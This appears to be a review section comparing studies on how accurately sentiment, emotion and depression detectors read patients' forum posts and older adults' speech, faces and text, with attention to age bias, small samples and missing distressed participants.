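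### What patients write to each other

Patients' own messages are closer to what a chatbot receives. *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health* (Li, Karampatakis and colleagues, 2025) used 200 posts from each of two British online forums, one for people with asthma and one for people with other lung conditions. Five researchers, one of them a general practitioner, labelled each post positive, neutral or negative, and the majority label became the reference. Large language models matched it for 81% to 89% of posts, compared with 48% to 72% for older methods.

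The older methods look even weaker when compared with a simple guess. In the second forum, 137 of the 200 posts were positive, so a program that called every post positive would have scored 68.5%. Negative posts matter more for care, and they show the gap between older and newer methods more clearly. Of the 54 negative posts in the asthma sample, VADER, a popular word list with rules for negation and emphasis, found 33. It also wrongly labelled 29 other posts as negative. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, found 46 and wrongly labelled 13 others as negative.

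Part of the gap comes from how the researchers set up the comparison. They gave the language models the same written rules that the human labellers had used, including rules for mixed and ambiguous posts. The older classifiers had been trained on tweets, many of them about Covid-19, and a program had labelled one large batch. Their poor results are good evidence that a detector trained on tweets does badly with patients, but weaker evidence of what a small classifier could do after training on patients' posts.

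Li, Karampatakis and colleagues also asked some models how confident they were in each label. When o3 was given a few worked examples, its stated confidence rose and fell with its accuracy, so a clinic could have staff check the cases where its confidence was low. A smaller version, o3-mini, nearly always gave a confidence above 0.8, so its scores would not help staff find the doubtful cases. GPT-4.1 had the same weakness.

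The patients did not report how they felt. An accuracy of 89% means that a model's label matched the expert panel's label for 89% of posts, and the experts agreed with one another only moderately (kappa 0.59 for the asthma forum and 0.52 for the other).

### A distress detector for cancer support groups

CancerChatCanada runs support groups in which people with cancer, or their carers, type to each other and a therapist for 90 minutes a week. The therapist can't see anyone's face and can easily miss a message from someone who is struggling when several people type at once. *Natural Language Processing–Based Virtual Cofacilitator for Online Cancer Support Groups* (Leung, Wouterloot and colleagues, 2021) sets out the plan for a program that estimates eight basic emotions and, at therapists' request, hopelessness, loneliness and distress. If a participant's risk score rises sharply from one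 half hour to the next, the program alerts the therapist.

During development, psychology students and two clinical psychologists checked the program's labels one sentence at a time, without the surrounding conversation. For example, the program mislabeled "I can still laugh at some pretty bad jokes" as sadness, presumably because of the word "bad". The team planned to keep correcting the program until it reached an F1 score of 0.80.

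The later evaluation, *Therapist Feedback and Implications on Adoption of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Co-Facilitator* (Leung, Ng and colleagues, 2023), reports an F1 of 0.71 for distress. It also compares the program's scores with participants' own reports of how they felt, which few studies of patients' text have done. Every 30 minutes, participants picked the emojis that matched their feelings from a set on the screen. The program's distress score correlated with their negative choices at 0.29 in the first half hour, 0.21 in the second and 0.17 in the third, though the last correlation could be due to chance. LIWC, a standard word-counting program, did worse, with correlations between 0.12 and 0.19.

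The distress scores had no relationship with a 22-item questionnaire about intrusive thoughts, avoidance and being on edge. This is weaker evidence against the scores than it seems, because participants completed the questionnaire before the group began, the scores came from the fourth weekly session, and a person's distress can change a lot in that time.

The therapists had mixed views. One received a warning about a participant, steered the group towards supporting that person, and was pleased with the result. But most participants were above the warning threshold, so a warning did little to distinguish one participant from another. Another complaint was that the program rated "toxic positivity", a refusal to admit to any bad feeling, as positive. One therapist thought the emojis gave more detailed information about distress than the warnings. This gives some support to asking patients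 how they feel, though the therapists couldn't see the emojis during the session and wanted to.

Only 28 of the 156 participants were 65 or over, too few to tell whether the program works as well for them. Another trial of the system, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Co-Facilitator (AICF) for Detecting and Monitoring Group Cohesion Outcomes* (Leung, Wouterloot and colleagues, 2024), was about the bond between group members rather than distress.

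### Older writers

Younger adults wrote most of the text that developers use to build and test these tools. Husein, Morales Valiente and Fernandes (2026), in *Dictionary choice matters when selecting tools for sentiment analysis*, examined whether this affects the results. They played clips of popular songs to younger and older adults, who wrote short descriptions of the memories the songs brought back and rated how pleasant or unpleasant those memories were. They then compared the output of five sentiment dictionaries with these ratings. VADER, designed for social media, did better on the younger adults' texts, while TextBlob, which takes more account of grammar, did better on the older adults' texts.

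The researchers attribute this to the older writers' more formal vocabulary and sentence structure. If they are right, the difference may depend on when people learned to write rather than on their age, and people who are now 50 may still write like social media users at 75. The result comes from a conference poster whose abstract gives no accuracy figures, so even the better dictionary for each group may have been poor. Writing about a song from one's youth also differs from telling a chatbot about a bad night, so the result may not hold for chatbot messages. It still gives developers a reason to test a tool on older writers before using it with them.

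Words may also carry different emotional weight at different ages. In *Age-Related Differences in Affective Norms for Chinese Words (AANC)* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021), 114 people aged 56 to 84 and 150 people aged 16 to 38 rated 2,061 four-character Chinese words. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.95 for valence, so they agreed closely on how pleasant the words were. The correlation was lower for arousal (0.73) and dominance (0.62). Some of that drop is noise, since arousal ratings also varied more within each age group.

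Older participants found negative words less arousing and more controllable than younger participants did, and positive words more arousing and less controllable. A word list based on young people's ratings would therefore usually show whether an older person's feeling was positive or negative, but could overstate or understate its strength. However, the two groups' ratings put 276 of the words, or 13%, in different categories (negative, neutral or positive). For example, younger participants rated "midterm exams" as negative and older participants rated it as neutral.

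Liu and colleagues cite a German study with a similar pattern, but also French and English studies in which older adults rated negative words as *more* arousing, so a developer can't apply one age correction to every language. The participants were rating words on a screen, and someone who rates "bereavement" as less arousing than a student does may still be devastated when writing about a wife's death.

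*Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Díaz, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) tested 15 sentiment tools on 121 sentences containing "old", "older" or "oldest" from a community of older bloggers, and on a copy of each sentence with "young", "younger" or "youngest" instead. The "young" versions were 66% more likely to be scored positive rather than neutral, but not significantly less likely to be scored negative. The study tested how the tools treat these words and didn't measure what the bloggers felt, so it doesn't show that sentiment tools misread older people, though it is sometimes cited as evidence of that. The tools also predate large language models.

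A developer can state the patient's age in a language model's instructions. In the study of social media posts by Li, Zhou and colleagues, giving the models the writers' age, gender and race only slightly improved the match with the writers' own labels. Stating a patient's age may also lead the model to rely on stereotypes. In *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), when 17 models played an older person, their emotional descriptions of pictures referred more often to their age or generation, and all 17 used fewer words for excitement. A model biased toward detecting nostalgia in an 80-year-old could miss that the patient is thrilled or restless.

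### Do larger models solve the problem?

*From Lexicons to Large Language Models* makes the strongest case that they do. It compares word lists, GPT-4o and BERT, a much smaller language model that the researchers trained further on labelled examples of each task. The scores are AUCs, which here measure how well each method ranks texts rather than patients.

| Task | Word list | Trained BERT | GPT-4o |
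|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad financial news | 0.716 | 0.999 | Over 0.999 |
| Resilience in tweets | 0.716 | 0.986 | 0.949 |
| Trust in health-care text | 0.669 | 0.848 | 0.844 |
| Anxiety in health-care text | 0.667 | 0.729 | 0.717 |

GPT-4o beat the word lists on every task and needed no large set of labelled examples. Its results also varied less by sex and race than those of the other methods, though the researchers did not test for differences by age. But on anxiety, the task closest to what a health chatbot does, it was only slightly better than a word list with some extra training. This is probably because a press release is written to announce good or bad news, whereas an anxious patient may write an ordinary message.

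A trained BERT model did about as well as GPT-4o on the health-care text, which suggests that suitable training examples can make up for a large difference in model size. The lung forum results fit this, since small classifiers trained on tweets failed there.

By contrast, a Flemish study found that Pattern, a simple tool based on a word list, was better than three language models adapted to Dutch at predicting how pleasant people found their experiences from what they wrote. For the study, *LLMs vs. Traditional Sentiment Tools in Psychology*, Kandala and Hoemann (2025) collected about 25,000 short texts from 102 Dutch speakers, who described what they were experiencing and rated its pleasantness from −50 to +50.

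The two results are compatible. The Dutch models were small by 2025 standards, with only seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and far less training text is available in Flemish than in English. The reference labels also differed, because the Flemish participants rated their own experience and trained annotators labelled the financial news. The comparison can't separate these explanations. A clinic that chooses a small model to keep patients' messages on its own computers may get worse results than it would from a free word list in the local language.

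Larger models also struggle to identify the emotions that writers report feeling. Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Unfeeling*, gathered more than 33,000 Reddit posts in which people named their own emotion, hid the emotion word, and asked 14 language models to supply it. One writer had just won a film role but felt afraid because the director did not know that the writer had never acted. The good news alone would suggest a different emotion. Without examples to learn from, none of the models, including GPT-4o, exceeded an accuracy of 0.4.

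This test is harsh because there were 251 possible emotions, and a model that answers "scared" instead of "afraid" is marked wrong. When Shu and colleagues broke each word down into basic emotions, they found that some models that had chosen the wrong word had still identified the right emotion. That is often good enough for a chatbot, since "scared" and "afraid" call for the same reply, unlike "scared" and "excited."

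All these models are now at least a year old, and current ones interpret long and indirect text considerably better. The only known 2026 test of current models on messages by patients or older adults is work with Spanish-speaking older adults that covered text alongside voice and face. Newer models would probably score higher on the lung forums, where the posts contained the evidence and the models had to interpret it as an expert would. A large gain on anxiety is less likely, because even a better model can't detect a feeling that the writer left out.

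### Irony, understatement and mixed feelings

Suppose a patient writes, "Lovely, another fortnight of injections." In Nielsen's list, "lovely" scores +3, and nothing else in the sentence offsets it. A large language model will usually recognise the irony. *So Many Opinions, So Many LLMs* (2026), a comparison of methods for analysing open-ended survey answers, concludes that language models interpret sarcasm better than older classifiers. But recognising irony only rules out the literal meaning. This patient may be miserable about the injections, or may be coping well and joking about them. People have similar trouble. Li, Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work that found differences between the sarcasm writers intend and the sarcasm readers perceive.

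Understatement is harder to detect because the words give no sign that anything is missing. "Not too bad, considering" scores −3 on Nielsen's list, but a tool that handles negation would score it as mildly positive. Either score could be right, since one man may give this answer out of habit, while another, a week out of hospital, may use it to hide that he hasn't slept for three nights. In the study by Li, Zhou and colleagues, "neutral" was among the labels on which both people and language models agreed least with the writers.

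Language models can also err by detecting too many emotions. Averaged across emotions in that study, the models detected half of the emotions that writers reported, compared with 29% for human readers of a similar background. Positive predictive value was 0.38 for both, so roughly six in ten of the emotions they attributed to writers were ones the writers had not chosen. A chatbot that readily infers hidden sadness from "not too bad" will sometimes be right, but it will often irritate people who meant what they wrote.

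As with faces and voices, it helps to compare what people write with what they usually write. If a man who usually writes three lines about his garden writes only "not too bad", the change is worth asking about. The Flemish data, with roughly 245 texts per person, would be suitable for testing whether a tool predicts a person's ratings better when it is given examples of their usual style.

Mixed feelings cause a different kind of error, because a detector can interpret every sentence correctly and still give a misleading result. Li, Karampatakis and colleagues note that a single forum post can combine gratitude to other members, anxiety about treatment and frustration with the health service. A hypothetical post might read, "You've all been so kind and the new inhaler is a great help. I just dread the nights." Most of it is positive, and an expert who has to choose one label could reasonably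 choose "positive". A detector that gives the same label counts as correct by the usual measure, even though the label leaves out the dread.

Allowing several labels for each message would solve part of this. Scoring each sentence separately would also help, but it would lose the context that irony and understatement depend on, as in the remark about bad jokes. A language model can read the whole post for context and then quote the sentence it rates most worrying. A nurse who sees "I just dread the nights" can ask whether the problem is breathlessness, loneliness or something else, which no emotion label would show.

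## Tests of emotion detection from voice and face in older adults

Emotion detectors that use voice or face may do worse on older patients. One possible reason is that most collections of emotional voices and faces come from younger people, so the detectors have had too few older people to learn from. Another is that age makes the signals themselves harder to interpret, for example because wrinkles hide small movements of the face. Recording more older people would solve the shortage of training data, but it would do little about unclear signals.

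### A simulated coach and 153 healthy volunteers

The European project EMPATHIC aimed to build a virtual coach to help older people stay healthy and independent. *Exploring Emotion Expression Recognition in Older Adults Interacting with a Virtual Coach* (Palmero, deVelasco and colleagues, 2023) used the project's recordings of 153 people in Spain, France and Norway, whose average age was 72. Each person sat alone at a computer and had two conversations of five to ten minutes with an animated coach, the second about eating habits. A hidden person controlled the coach, a method known as a Wizard of Oz study.

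Observers supplied the reference labels. Nine native speakers, three per country, listened to the audio and marked where a voice was calm, pleased, puzzled, sad or tense. Six others watched the video without sound and marked where a face was happy, pensive, surprised, angry or sad; unmarked parts counted as neutral. When observers disagreed too often, they discussed the recordings and labelled them again. Their final agreement (kappa between 0.55 and 0.79) is therefore probably higher than independent observers would have reached.

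Observers labelled about 75,700 partly overlapping three-second stretches of the participants' speech, marking 95% as calm, only 152 as sad and 92 as tense. In 3.7 million video frames, the two observers in each country never agreed that a face was sad. A detector can't learn from so few examples, so the researchers dropped the rare labels. They kept three labels for the voice (calm, pleased and puzzled) and three for the face (neutral, happy and pensive).

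The best combinations of voice, face, gaze and head movement reached an accuracy of about 68% on the audio labels and 72% to 74% on the video labels. Palmero and colleagues calculated accuracy by working out the share of each of the three labels that the detector got right and then averaging the shares, so that rare labels counted as much as common ones. A program that always answered "calm" would be right about 95% of the time, but on this measure it would score 100% for calm and zero for the other two labels, an average of 33%, which is about half the detector's score.

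The averaged figure is a fair way to compare detectors, but it doesn't show how often a chatbot would be wrong in a conversation. The table below shows the detector's results scaled to 1,000 stretches of speech with the same mix of labels as the recordings.

| Observers' label | Stretches of speech | Detector agrees | Detector gives a different label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 957 | 724 (76%) | 233 |
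| Pleased | 23 | 16 (68%) | 7 |
| Puzzled | 20 | 12 (62%) | 8 |

The detector would label at least 261 stretches as pleased or puzzled, and only 28 of those labels, roughly one in ten, would be right. If a woman spoke calmly for five minutes and the system estimated her emotion every three seconds, it would misread her about 24 times. That is tolerable if the coach only offers to explain something again, but it would not be if each reading went into a medical record.

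Emotion labels also differed between audio and video. When a face was labelled happy in the video, people listening to the same moment labelled the voice pleased only 30% of the time. Adding facial data to voice data raised accuracy on the audio labels by less than two percentage points. Gaze and head movement helped more with the video labels, mainly because people tend to look away while they think.

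Expanding the training data to all three countries helped the detector classify Spanish and Norwegian voices but reduced its accuracy on French voices by up to 4.1 percentage points. The researchers suspect that the French speakers sounded different when pleased.

This is a useful test of whether a coach can notice that a healthy person is pleased or puzzled. It can't show how well the detector would pick up distress, because the participants showed almost none. It also can't show whether older people are harder to read than younger ones, since every participant was in their mid-sixties or older.

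### Neutral faces read as sad, complaints read as neutral

Palmero and colleagues trained their detector on the kind of people they tested it on, but a clinic or a small company is more likely to use a ready-made model. In *Experimenting with Affective Computing Models in Video Interviews with Spanish-speaking Older Adults*, López Camuñas, Bustos and colleagues (2025) tested ready-made models on the 78 Spanish participants of the same project. They compared the observers' labels with the results of two facial expression models and a model that classifies Spanish text as positive, negative or neutral.

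The facial models usually recognised happy faces, but they often labelled neutral faces as sad and tended to label pensive faces as sad or neutral. The Spanish observers never agreed that a frame showed sadness, so by their standard every "sad" label from the models was a false alarm. The observers may, however, have missed some sadness.

The text model made the opposite kind of mistake: its errors leaned towards neutral and positive, and it often labelled negative statements as neutral. It was trained on Spanish social media posts, where people probably complain more bluntly than a polite 70-year-old does to a virtual coach. Classifiers trained on tweets also did badly on messages from British lung patients.

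These two errors would have opposite effects on a chatbot's replies. Suppose a woman of 80 says in an even voice that nobody has visited since Christmas, then listens quietly to the reply. If the chatbot relies on her words, it may treat the remark as small talk and move on to her diet. If it relies on the camera, it may mistake her listening face for a sad one and console her, and it may do so again the next day because her resting face will be the same.

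Combining the two models doesn't solve this. If the chatbot sends an alert only when both models detect a problem, the text model will block alerts that should go out. If either model is enough, the camera will trigger many false alerts. Averaging the two scores could give a believable result if their errors happen to cancel, but it would be a poor guide to any change in how she feels. More readings wouldn't help much either, because averaging them removes random errors, and the camera's error comes from the shape of her face.

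Smiles were also a poor guide to whether people were saying something positive. In the conversations with the coach, observers rated the words as positive in 34.0% of the moments when the software detected a smile and 33.3% of the moments when it did not. López Camuñas and colleagues think many of the smiles were a courtesy to the coach.

The text model's agreement with the observers also varied widely among participants, from 25% to 80%, which an average over all 78 people would hide. For a patient at the bottom of that range, the model would be wrong three times out of four, and neither the patient nor the clinic would know without checking.

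The researchers also recorded a human interviewer talking with 16 other people, whose average age was 77. The text model gave these interviews more negative labels than it had given conversations with the virtual coach. Nobody had yet labelled the interviews by hand, so the model's labels may be wrong. But they fit the idea that people are more guarded, or just more polite, with a machine. If so, results from tests on conversations between humans would not apply to a chatbot.

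### Wrinkles, or too few older faces to learn from

In *Bridging the gap in FER*, Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025) found that neural networks also misread older faces as sad in photographs, so the error is not limited to those 78 people. They trained three networks on about 257,000 pictures of faces from the AffectNet collection and tested them on posed photographs of children, adults under 60 and people aged 60 or over. Each older face showed one of five emotions or a neutral expression, with 114 photographs of each.

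All three networks did worse on the older faces than on those of adults under 60. The largest drop was for neutral expressions, which the networks often classified as sad or angry. They also confused sadness with disgust more often in older people. The researchers then mapped which parts of the face influenced the networks most. These were roughly the same for neutral, sad and angry faces: the areas around the forehead, the eyes and the corners of the mouth. Age changes these areas, so a fold beside the mouth may affect the networks' output in the same way as a downturned mouth.

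The networks recognised at least one emotion, fear, better in older faces, because they confused it less with surprise. One of the three networks did slightly worse on children than on older people. Children, like older people, are rare in AffectNet, which suggests that the training data are at least part of the problem.

The researchers tested this by changing how the networks learned, without adding any older faces. In ordinary training, a mistake on a common kind of picture counts as much as a mistake on a rare one, so the network does best by concentrating on the common kinds. Gaya-Morey and colleagues gave each picture a weight:

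weight = *N*ₘᵢₙ / *N*

*N* is the number of training pictures with the same expression and age group, and *N*ₘᵢₙ is the number in the smallest such group. If the smallest group had 200 pictures of sad older adults and another had 20,000 of happy younger adults, each sad older face would count 100 times as much as each happy younger one. AffectNet does not record ages, so another program estimated them, with a typical error of about five years.

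| Best-performing network (F1 score) | Adults under 60 | Aged 60 or over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Training weighted by age and expression | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.04 |

Changing the weights closed more than half of the gap, mostly because the network misclassified fewer neutral faces. This is the best evidence here that much of the problem comes from how developers train detectors rather than from older faces themselves. A vendor whose product does badly on older faces therefore has an inexpensive fix to try first.

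The remaining gap is hard to interpret because the photographs of younger adults came from five collections, but only one suitable collection had enough people over 60. Some of the difference may therefore come from lighting, cameras or instructions. That collection has been the main test for years. Gaya-Morey and colleagues report that when Kim and colleagues used it in 2021 to compare four commercial systems, the systems also did best on younger faces and worst on older ones, especially with anger and neutral expressions.

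These three confirmations are not independent, because the ready-made facial models that López Camuñas and colleagues used were also trained on AffectNet. The common error may partly reflect how people labelled that dataset. Posed photographs also show expressions at their clearest, so an F1 score of 0.81 on them is weak evidence of how well a model would perform on a patient who is talking, chewing or half turned away from the tablet.

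### Training on one age group and testing on another

A cross-age test measures more directly whether what a detector learns from one age group holds for another. The developer trains the detector on one age group, tests it on another, and compares the result with that of a detector trained on the second group.

Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (2023) report an early test of emotion detection from speech in *Cross-Lingual Cross-Age Group Adaptation for Low-Resource Elderly Speech Emotion Recognition*. They combined six existing collections of emotional speech in English and Mandarin and divided the speakers into two groups, aged 20 to 59 and aged 60 or over. The scores below are F1 scores for the older group, on a scale from 0 to 100.

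| Detector learned from | Older English speakers | Older Mandarin speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Younger adults only | 40 | 27 |
| Older adults only | 55 | 57 |
| Both | 67 | 60 |

A detector trained only on younger people's voices did badly on older people's. Adding younger voices to the older training data still helped, especially in English, which had about 1,500 training recordings from the older group and 28,000 from the younger. A detector trained on older people also did badly on younger ones, scoring 28 in English, compared with 70 for a detector trained on younger adults. Failure in both directions would be expected if the age groups differ, but not if older voices simply carry less emotion.

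These figures need some caution because one 64-year-old actress, the only older speaker in the Canadian collection TESS, made nearly half of the English training recordings of older speakers and over 40% of the test recordings. A detector that learned how she sounds when angry would score well without having learned much about older people.

Fournier, Azzakhnini and colleagues (2026), in *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition*, made a much better-controlled comparison in a setting close to health care, computerised cognitive training. This training consists of exercises for memory, attention, language and planning, mainly for people whose abilities are declining. An earlier study had recorded French-speaking older adults, some healthy and some with mild cognitive impairment, doing these exercises with a virtual assistant that a hidden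 person operated. Fournier and colleagues repeated it with 52 young adults, with an average age of 21, using the same exercises and the same kind of assistant.

To provoke emotion, the researchers misled 32 of the young participants. The assistant might say an exercise was easy when it was hard, or criticise the participant afterwards. Six students then labelled 1,496 short clips of the young adults. They rated 23 emotions and five appraisal dimensions: whether the situation is unexpected, whether it is pleasant, whether it helps the person's goals, whether the person can cope with it, and how alert the person seems. The last dimension is the same as the arousal scale.

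The comparison between ages used only the five emotions that observers had labelled most reliably in both groups: relaxed, interested, frustrated, annoyed and surprised. Sadness was not among them. It was the rarest of the 23 labels in the young adults' clips, and the only one whose presence observers agreed on no better than chance.

#### What the score measures

Fournier and colleagues scored the detectors with the concordance correlation coefficient, as El-Tawil and colleagues did with their speech models. A cross-age test shows why this measure is stricter than an ordinary correlation. Suppose observers rate how well older people are coping on a scale from 0 to 1, and their ratings have an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A detector's ratings correlate with theirs at 0.8.

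- If the detector's ratings have the same average and spread, the coefficient is also 0.8.
- If the detector rates everyone 0.2 too low, it falls to 0.53.
- If the ratings are too low and also only half as spread out, it falls to 0.36.

In all three cases the detector distinguishes a person's better moments from worse ones equally well. A low score after a change of age group can therefore mean that the detector no longer tracks the feeling, or only that it needs recalibrating, as the model of American faces did in Japan. Fournier and colleagues used this coefficient throughout, so their results don't show which explanation is correct.

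#### What carried over between ages

The researchers treated scores within about 0.1 of zero as no better than chance. They then calculated Bayes factors, which measure how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. They counted a factor of 3 as moderate evidence, 10 as strong and 100 as decisive.

| What the detector estimated | Tested on | Learned from the same age group | Learned from the other age group |
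|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion labels | Young adults | Above chance (7) | At chance level (19) |
| Emotion labels | Older adults | Above chance (over 100) | Inconclusive (2) |
| Appraisal dimensions | Young adults | Above chance (over 1,000) | Above chance (57) |
| Appraisal dimensions | Older adults | Above chance (over 1,000) | Above chance (14) |

A detector trained to recognise emotion labels such as "frustrated" in older people's faces and voices did not work on students. The result for training on students and testing on older people, which matters more for health chatbots, was inconclusive. Detection of the appraisal dimensions stayed above chance in both directions. This fits the theory behind them, in which people of different ages may show frustration differently but make the same kind of underlying judgement, such as "this is blocking me and I can't do anything about it".

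The paper's title claims a little more than this, however. If appraisal dimensions were more robust to a change of age group, they should have lost less accuracy than the labels did, but the statistical analysis found decisive evidence against such a difference. Both kinds of detector lost about the same amount of accuracy, and the appraisal detectors stayed above chance because they started higher. Developers still have good reason to prefer them, because a detector's accuracy after the change is what matters. But appraisal dimensions don't reduce the loss, and a detector for older patients still needs older people in its training data.

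Even the better scores are modest. When training and testing both used young adults, the coefficient averaged 0.25 for emotion labels and 0.37 for appraisal dimensions. It was highest for pleasantness, coping and whether the situation helped the person's goals (0.47 to 0.48), and lowest for annoyance (0.12). The human observers didn't agree closely either, as their ratings on the three highest-scoring scales had correlations of 0.43 to 0.49.

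The words contributed the most, followed by the voice and then the face. Measurements of facial muscle movements alone scored 0.03 on average for the emotion labels, which is practically nothing. A camera is also the most intrusive of the three sources.

#### Higher scores on older adults

The detectors performed better on the older adults than on the young ones, regardless of which group they were trained on or what they estimated. The evidence was decisive, and it is hard to reconcile with the common assumption that older people's emotions are harder to read.

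Fournier and colleagues suggest that the older participants were more engaged. These participants reported in questionnaires that they liked the assistant more, tired less and felt less inclined to give up, and people who care about an exercise probably show more emotion when it goes well or badly. The researchers also say that older adults express emotion in a more stable and consistent way. Either explanation could be true, but only the second is about age itself. The first depends on enjoying memory exercises, so it might not hold for a chatbot that asks about blood pressure every morning.

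The older group may also have had an advantage because the researchers reused models and settings that they had selected in their earlier study for their performance on the older adults' recordings. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but a fair comparison would choose the settings separately for each age group.

Training on both age groups together gave no better results than training only on the group being tested. In the study by Cahyawijaya and colleagues, however, adding younger voices improved results for older English speakers, probably because the study had so few recordings of them.

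#### A small study that found no age difference

In *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (2025), Borre, Wold and colleagues asked 12 teenagers and 12 adults aged 55 to 82 to say "It is time to get ready" in happy, sad, angry and calm voices, in English and in their native Danish. A ready-made speech model rated each recording on valence and arousal scales. The researchers measured how far each rating was from the target point for the intended emotion and found no significant difference between the age groups.

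A study with 12 people in each group has a good chance of detecting only a very large difference, of about 1.2 standard deviations. For example, the older adults' sad voices in Danish were further from the target than the teenagers' (0.37 against 0.29), but with so few people, that difference could be due to chance.

In the pilot study, the targets for happy, sad and angry were each 0.5 from the neutral midpoint of the scales. If the main study used the same targets, a program that always answered "neutral" would have missed these three emotions by 0.5. The speech model missed happy by 0.47 to 0.59 and angry by 0.44 to 0.59, depending on the age group and language. For these two emotions, it performed equally for both age groups mainly because it worked for neither. It did better with sad and calm voices. A vendor could truthfully advertise such a result as "no age bias", so a claim of equal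 performance is of little use unless the vendor also reports how well the model performed.

The cross-age tests suggest that detectors' errors with older adults are more likely to come from a mismatch between training data and patients than from any general weakness in how older people express emotion. A clinic can usefully ask a vendor how many people over 65 were in the detector's training data, and how well it scored on other people in that age group.

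### Language models that listen

Most of the detectors above rely on components from 2019 to 2021. Newer language models can take speech directly and answer in words, without a separate emotion detector, so the older results may underestimate how well these models detect emotion.

*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) tested eight such models on speakers of different ages, though not on emotion. Most performed about equally well across groups on tasks involving the content of speech, such as transcription and question answering. They were worse at recognising a speaker's age, and five of the eight had trouble with older speakers in particular. Qwen3-Omni, a newer model, was much better at this than its predecessor. A model that can't recognise that a speaker is old can't allow for age when it interprets a slow or quiet voice. Even if it does recognise age, it may fall back on stereotypes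 instead of using the information well.

Small transcription errors also affect emotion detection, because a misheard word can change what a sentence conveys. In *MedVoiceBias* (2025), a study of how a speaker's voice affects the clinical decisions of such models, the word error rate was 8.9% for speakers aged 60 or over and 6.1% for those in their twenties. Each group had only a few voices, and the study kept only speakers whose age was obvious from the sound, so the gap could well be different among patients.

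### Who the tests leave out

The people in these studies were mostly in their sixties and seventies and in good health. EMPATHIC accepted only people with good hearing and sight who lived independently. Its participants had an average age of 72, with a standard deviation of about 7, so few can have been over 85. Older people are also scarce in the data that developers use. Borre and colleagues cite a survey in which only five of 92 large AI data sets included people aged 65 or over. According to Fournier and colleagues, an earlier review by Gaya-Morey and others of software that reads older people's facial expressions also found too little variety in age, and reported that use outside the laboratory was still rare and experimental.

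Illness can alter a face or voice in ways that imitate or hide emotion, but the tests include few people with such illnesses. Some of the older adults in the cognitive training study had mild cognitive impairment, but the published comparison groups them with the healthy participants. In *DementiaBank-Emotion*, Jeong, Liao and colleagues (2026) began to fill this gap for Alzheimer's disease. They had observers label the emotions in recordings of 54 people with the disease and 54 healthy people of similar age, all describing the same picture of a chaotic kitchen, but they did not test a detector.

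The observers could not agree on a label for 137 of the 752 utterances (18%) by people with Alzheimer's, compared with 9 of 740 (1%) for the healthy group. Many of the unresolved utterances were short, quiet and flat. Part of the difference comes from the procedure, since a label needed a majority of five observers for the Alzheimer's group but of only three for the healthy group. Agreement was low for both groups (kappa between 0.23 and 0.31, excluding a first batch labelled before the observers had any training).

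Laughter was particularly hard to interpret. People with Alzheimer's often laughed to cover their embarrassment when they could not find a word, and the observers needed workshops with a psychiatrist and the director of a memory care home to learn to tell this from amusement. A detector without such training would probably mistake this laughter for joy. The more experienced observers said they listened for changes from each speaker's usual pattern instead of applying fixed rules.

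Distressed people are also missing from these tests. Palmero and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers for a study of a virtual coach are likely to be fairly cheerful and curious about technology. Sadness was too rare to test in EMPATHIC and was not on the final list of emotions in the cognitive training study. In the other tests, examples of sadness came mostly from posed photographs, acted speech and videos of older people reacting to things they were shown. This is a serious gap for any product marketed as able to notice when an older person is low. Tests of detecting depression from the voice do include people with known symptoms, but they measure an illness that lasts for weeks rather than a feeling in the moment.

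The conversation studies also leave out participants' own views of their feelings, since observers supplied the labels in both EMPATHIC and the cognitive training study. For the *MECO* dataset, Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) showed older adults videos chosen to evoke emotions, recorded several signals at once, assessed their cognition and asked them to rate their own feelings. A developer could use this dataset to check whether a detector tracks what older people feel or only how they appear to others, although watching a video is quite different from talking to a chatbot about one's health.

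Finally, researchers made most of these recordings under good conditions. The young adults in the cognitive training study, like the older adults before them, sat in a quiet room with a headset microphone and a camera at a fixed distance. At home, a patient may leave the television on and prop up a tablet so that it films the face from below, against a bright window. The patient may also have taken out a hearing aid or dentures, and removing either can change how a person speaks.

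## How well conversations reveal depression and crisis when checked against clinical measures

Few of the tests on older adults' voices and faces included anyone in distress, but studies of depression and crisis detection include distressed people or at least realistic accounts of them. These studies also score detectors against a depression questionnaire, a diagnosis or clinicians' judgement, rather than a stranger's impression of a few seconds of speech. These measures come closer to showing whether a patient is ill or in danger, which is what a nurse needs to know.

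### Depression in a minute of speech

*Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of Kintsugi Voice, a program that analyses how people speak rather than what they say. In the study, 14,898 adults in the United States and Canada answered the question "How was your day?" aloud for at least 25 seconds and filled in the PHQ-9. A score of 10 or more out of 27 counted as moderate to severe depression. The researchers trained the program on 10,442 of the recordings and tested it on the other 4,456.

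The program had a sensitivity of 71.3% and a specificity of 73.5%. These figures leave out 920 people, about a fifth of the test group, for whom it gave no result and recommended further evaluation. The researchers had also excluded 6,574 otherwise eligible people, nearly a third, because their audio was invalid. They also seem to have used the test group to tune the program, which would somewhat inflate the results. Three of the five researchers work for, and own part of, the company that makes the program.

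| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 71.9% | 71.8% |
| 60 or over | 63.4% | 86.8% |
| Women | 74.0% | 68.9% |
| Men | 59.3% | 83.9% |

The program missed more than a third of the depressed people aged 60 or over. Its true sensitivity for this group could be between about 54% and 72%, a wide range because few older people took part (the average age was 37). But the program also raised fewer false alarms among older people than among younger people, so it may be no worse at telling depressed older people from healthy ones. If it generally gives older voices lower scores, using a single cut-off for everyone would produce this pattern. In that case, a lower cut-off for people aged 60 or over would find more of those who are depressed but also raise more false alarms.

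The results for men follow the same pattern. Mazur and colleagues suggest that the program had too few men to learn from, since they made up only 27% of the training group. It may also have learned to treat a masculine voice as a sign that someone is not depressed, because depression is less common among men. The researchers did not ask about other illnesses, so nobody knows how the program would score a patient whose voice is flat because of Parkinson's disease.

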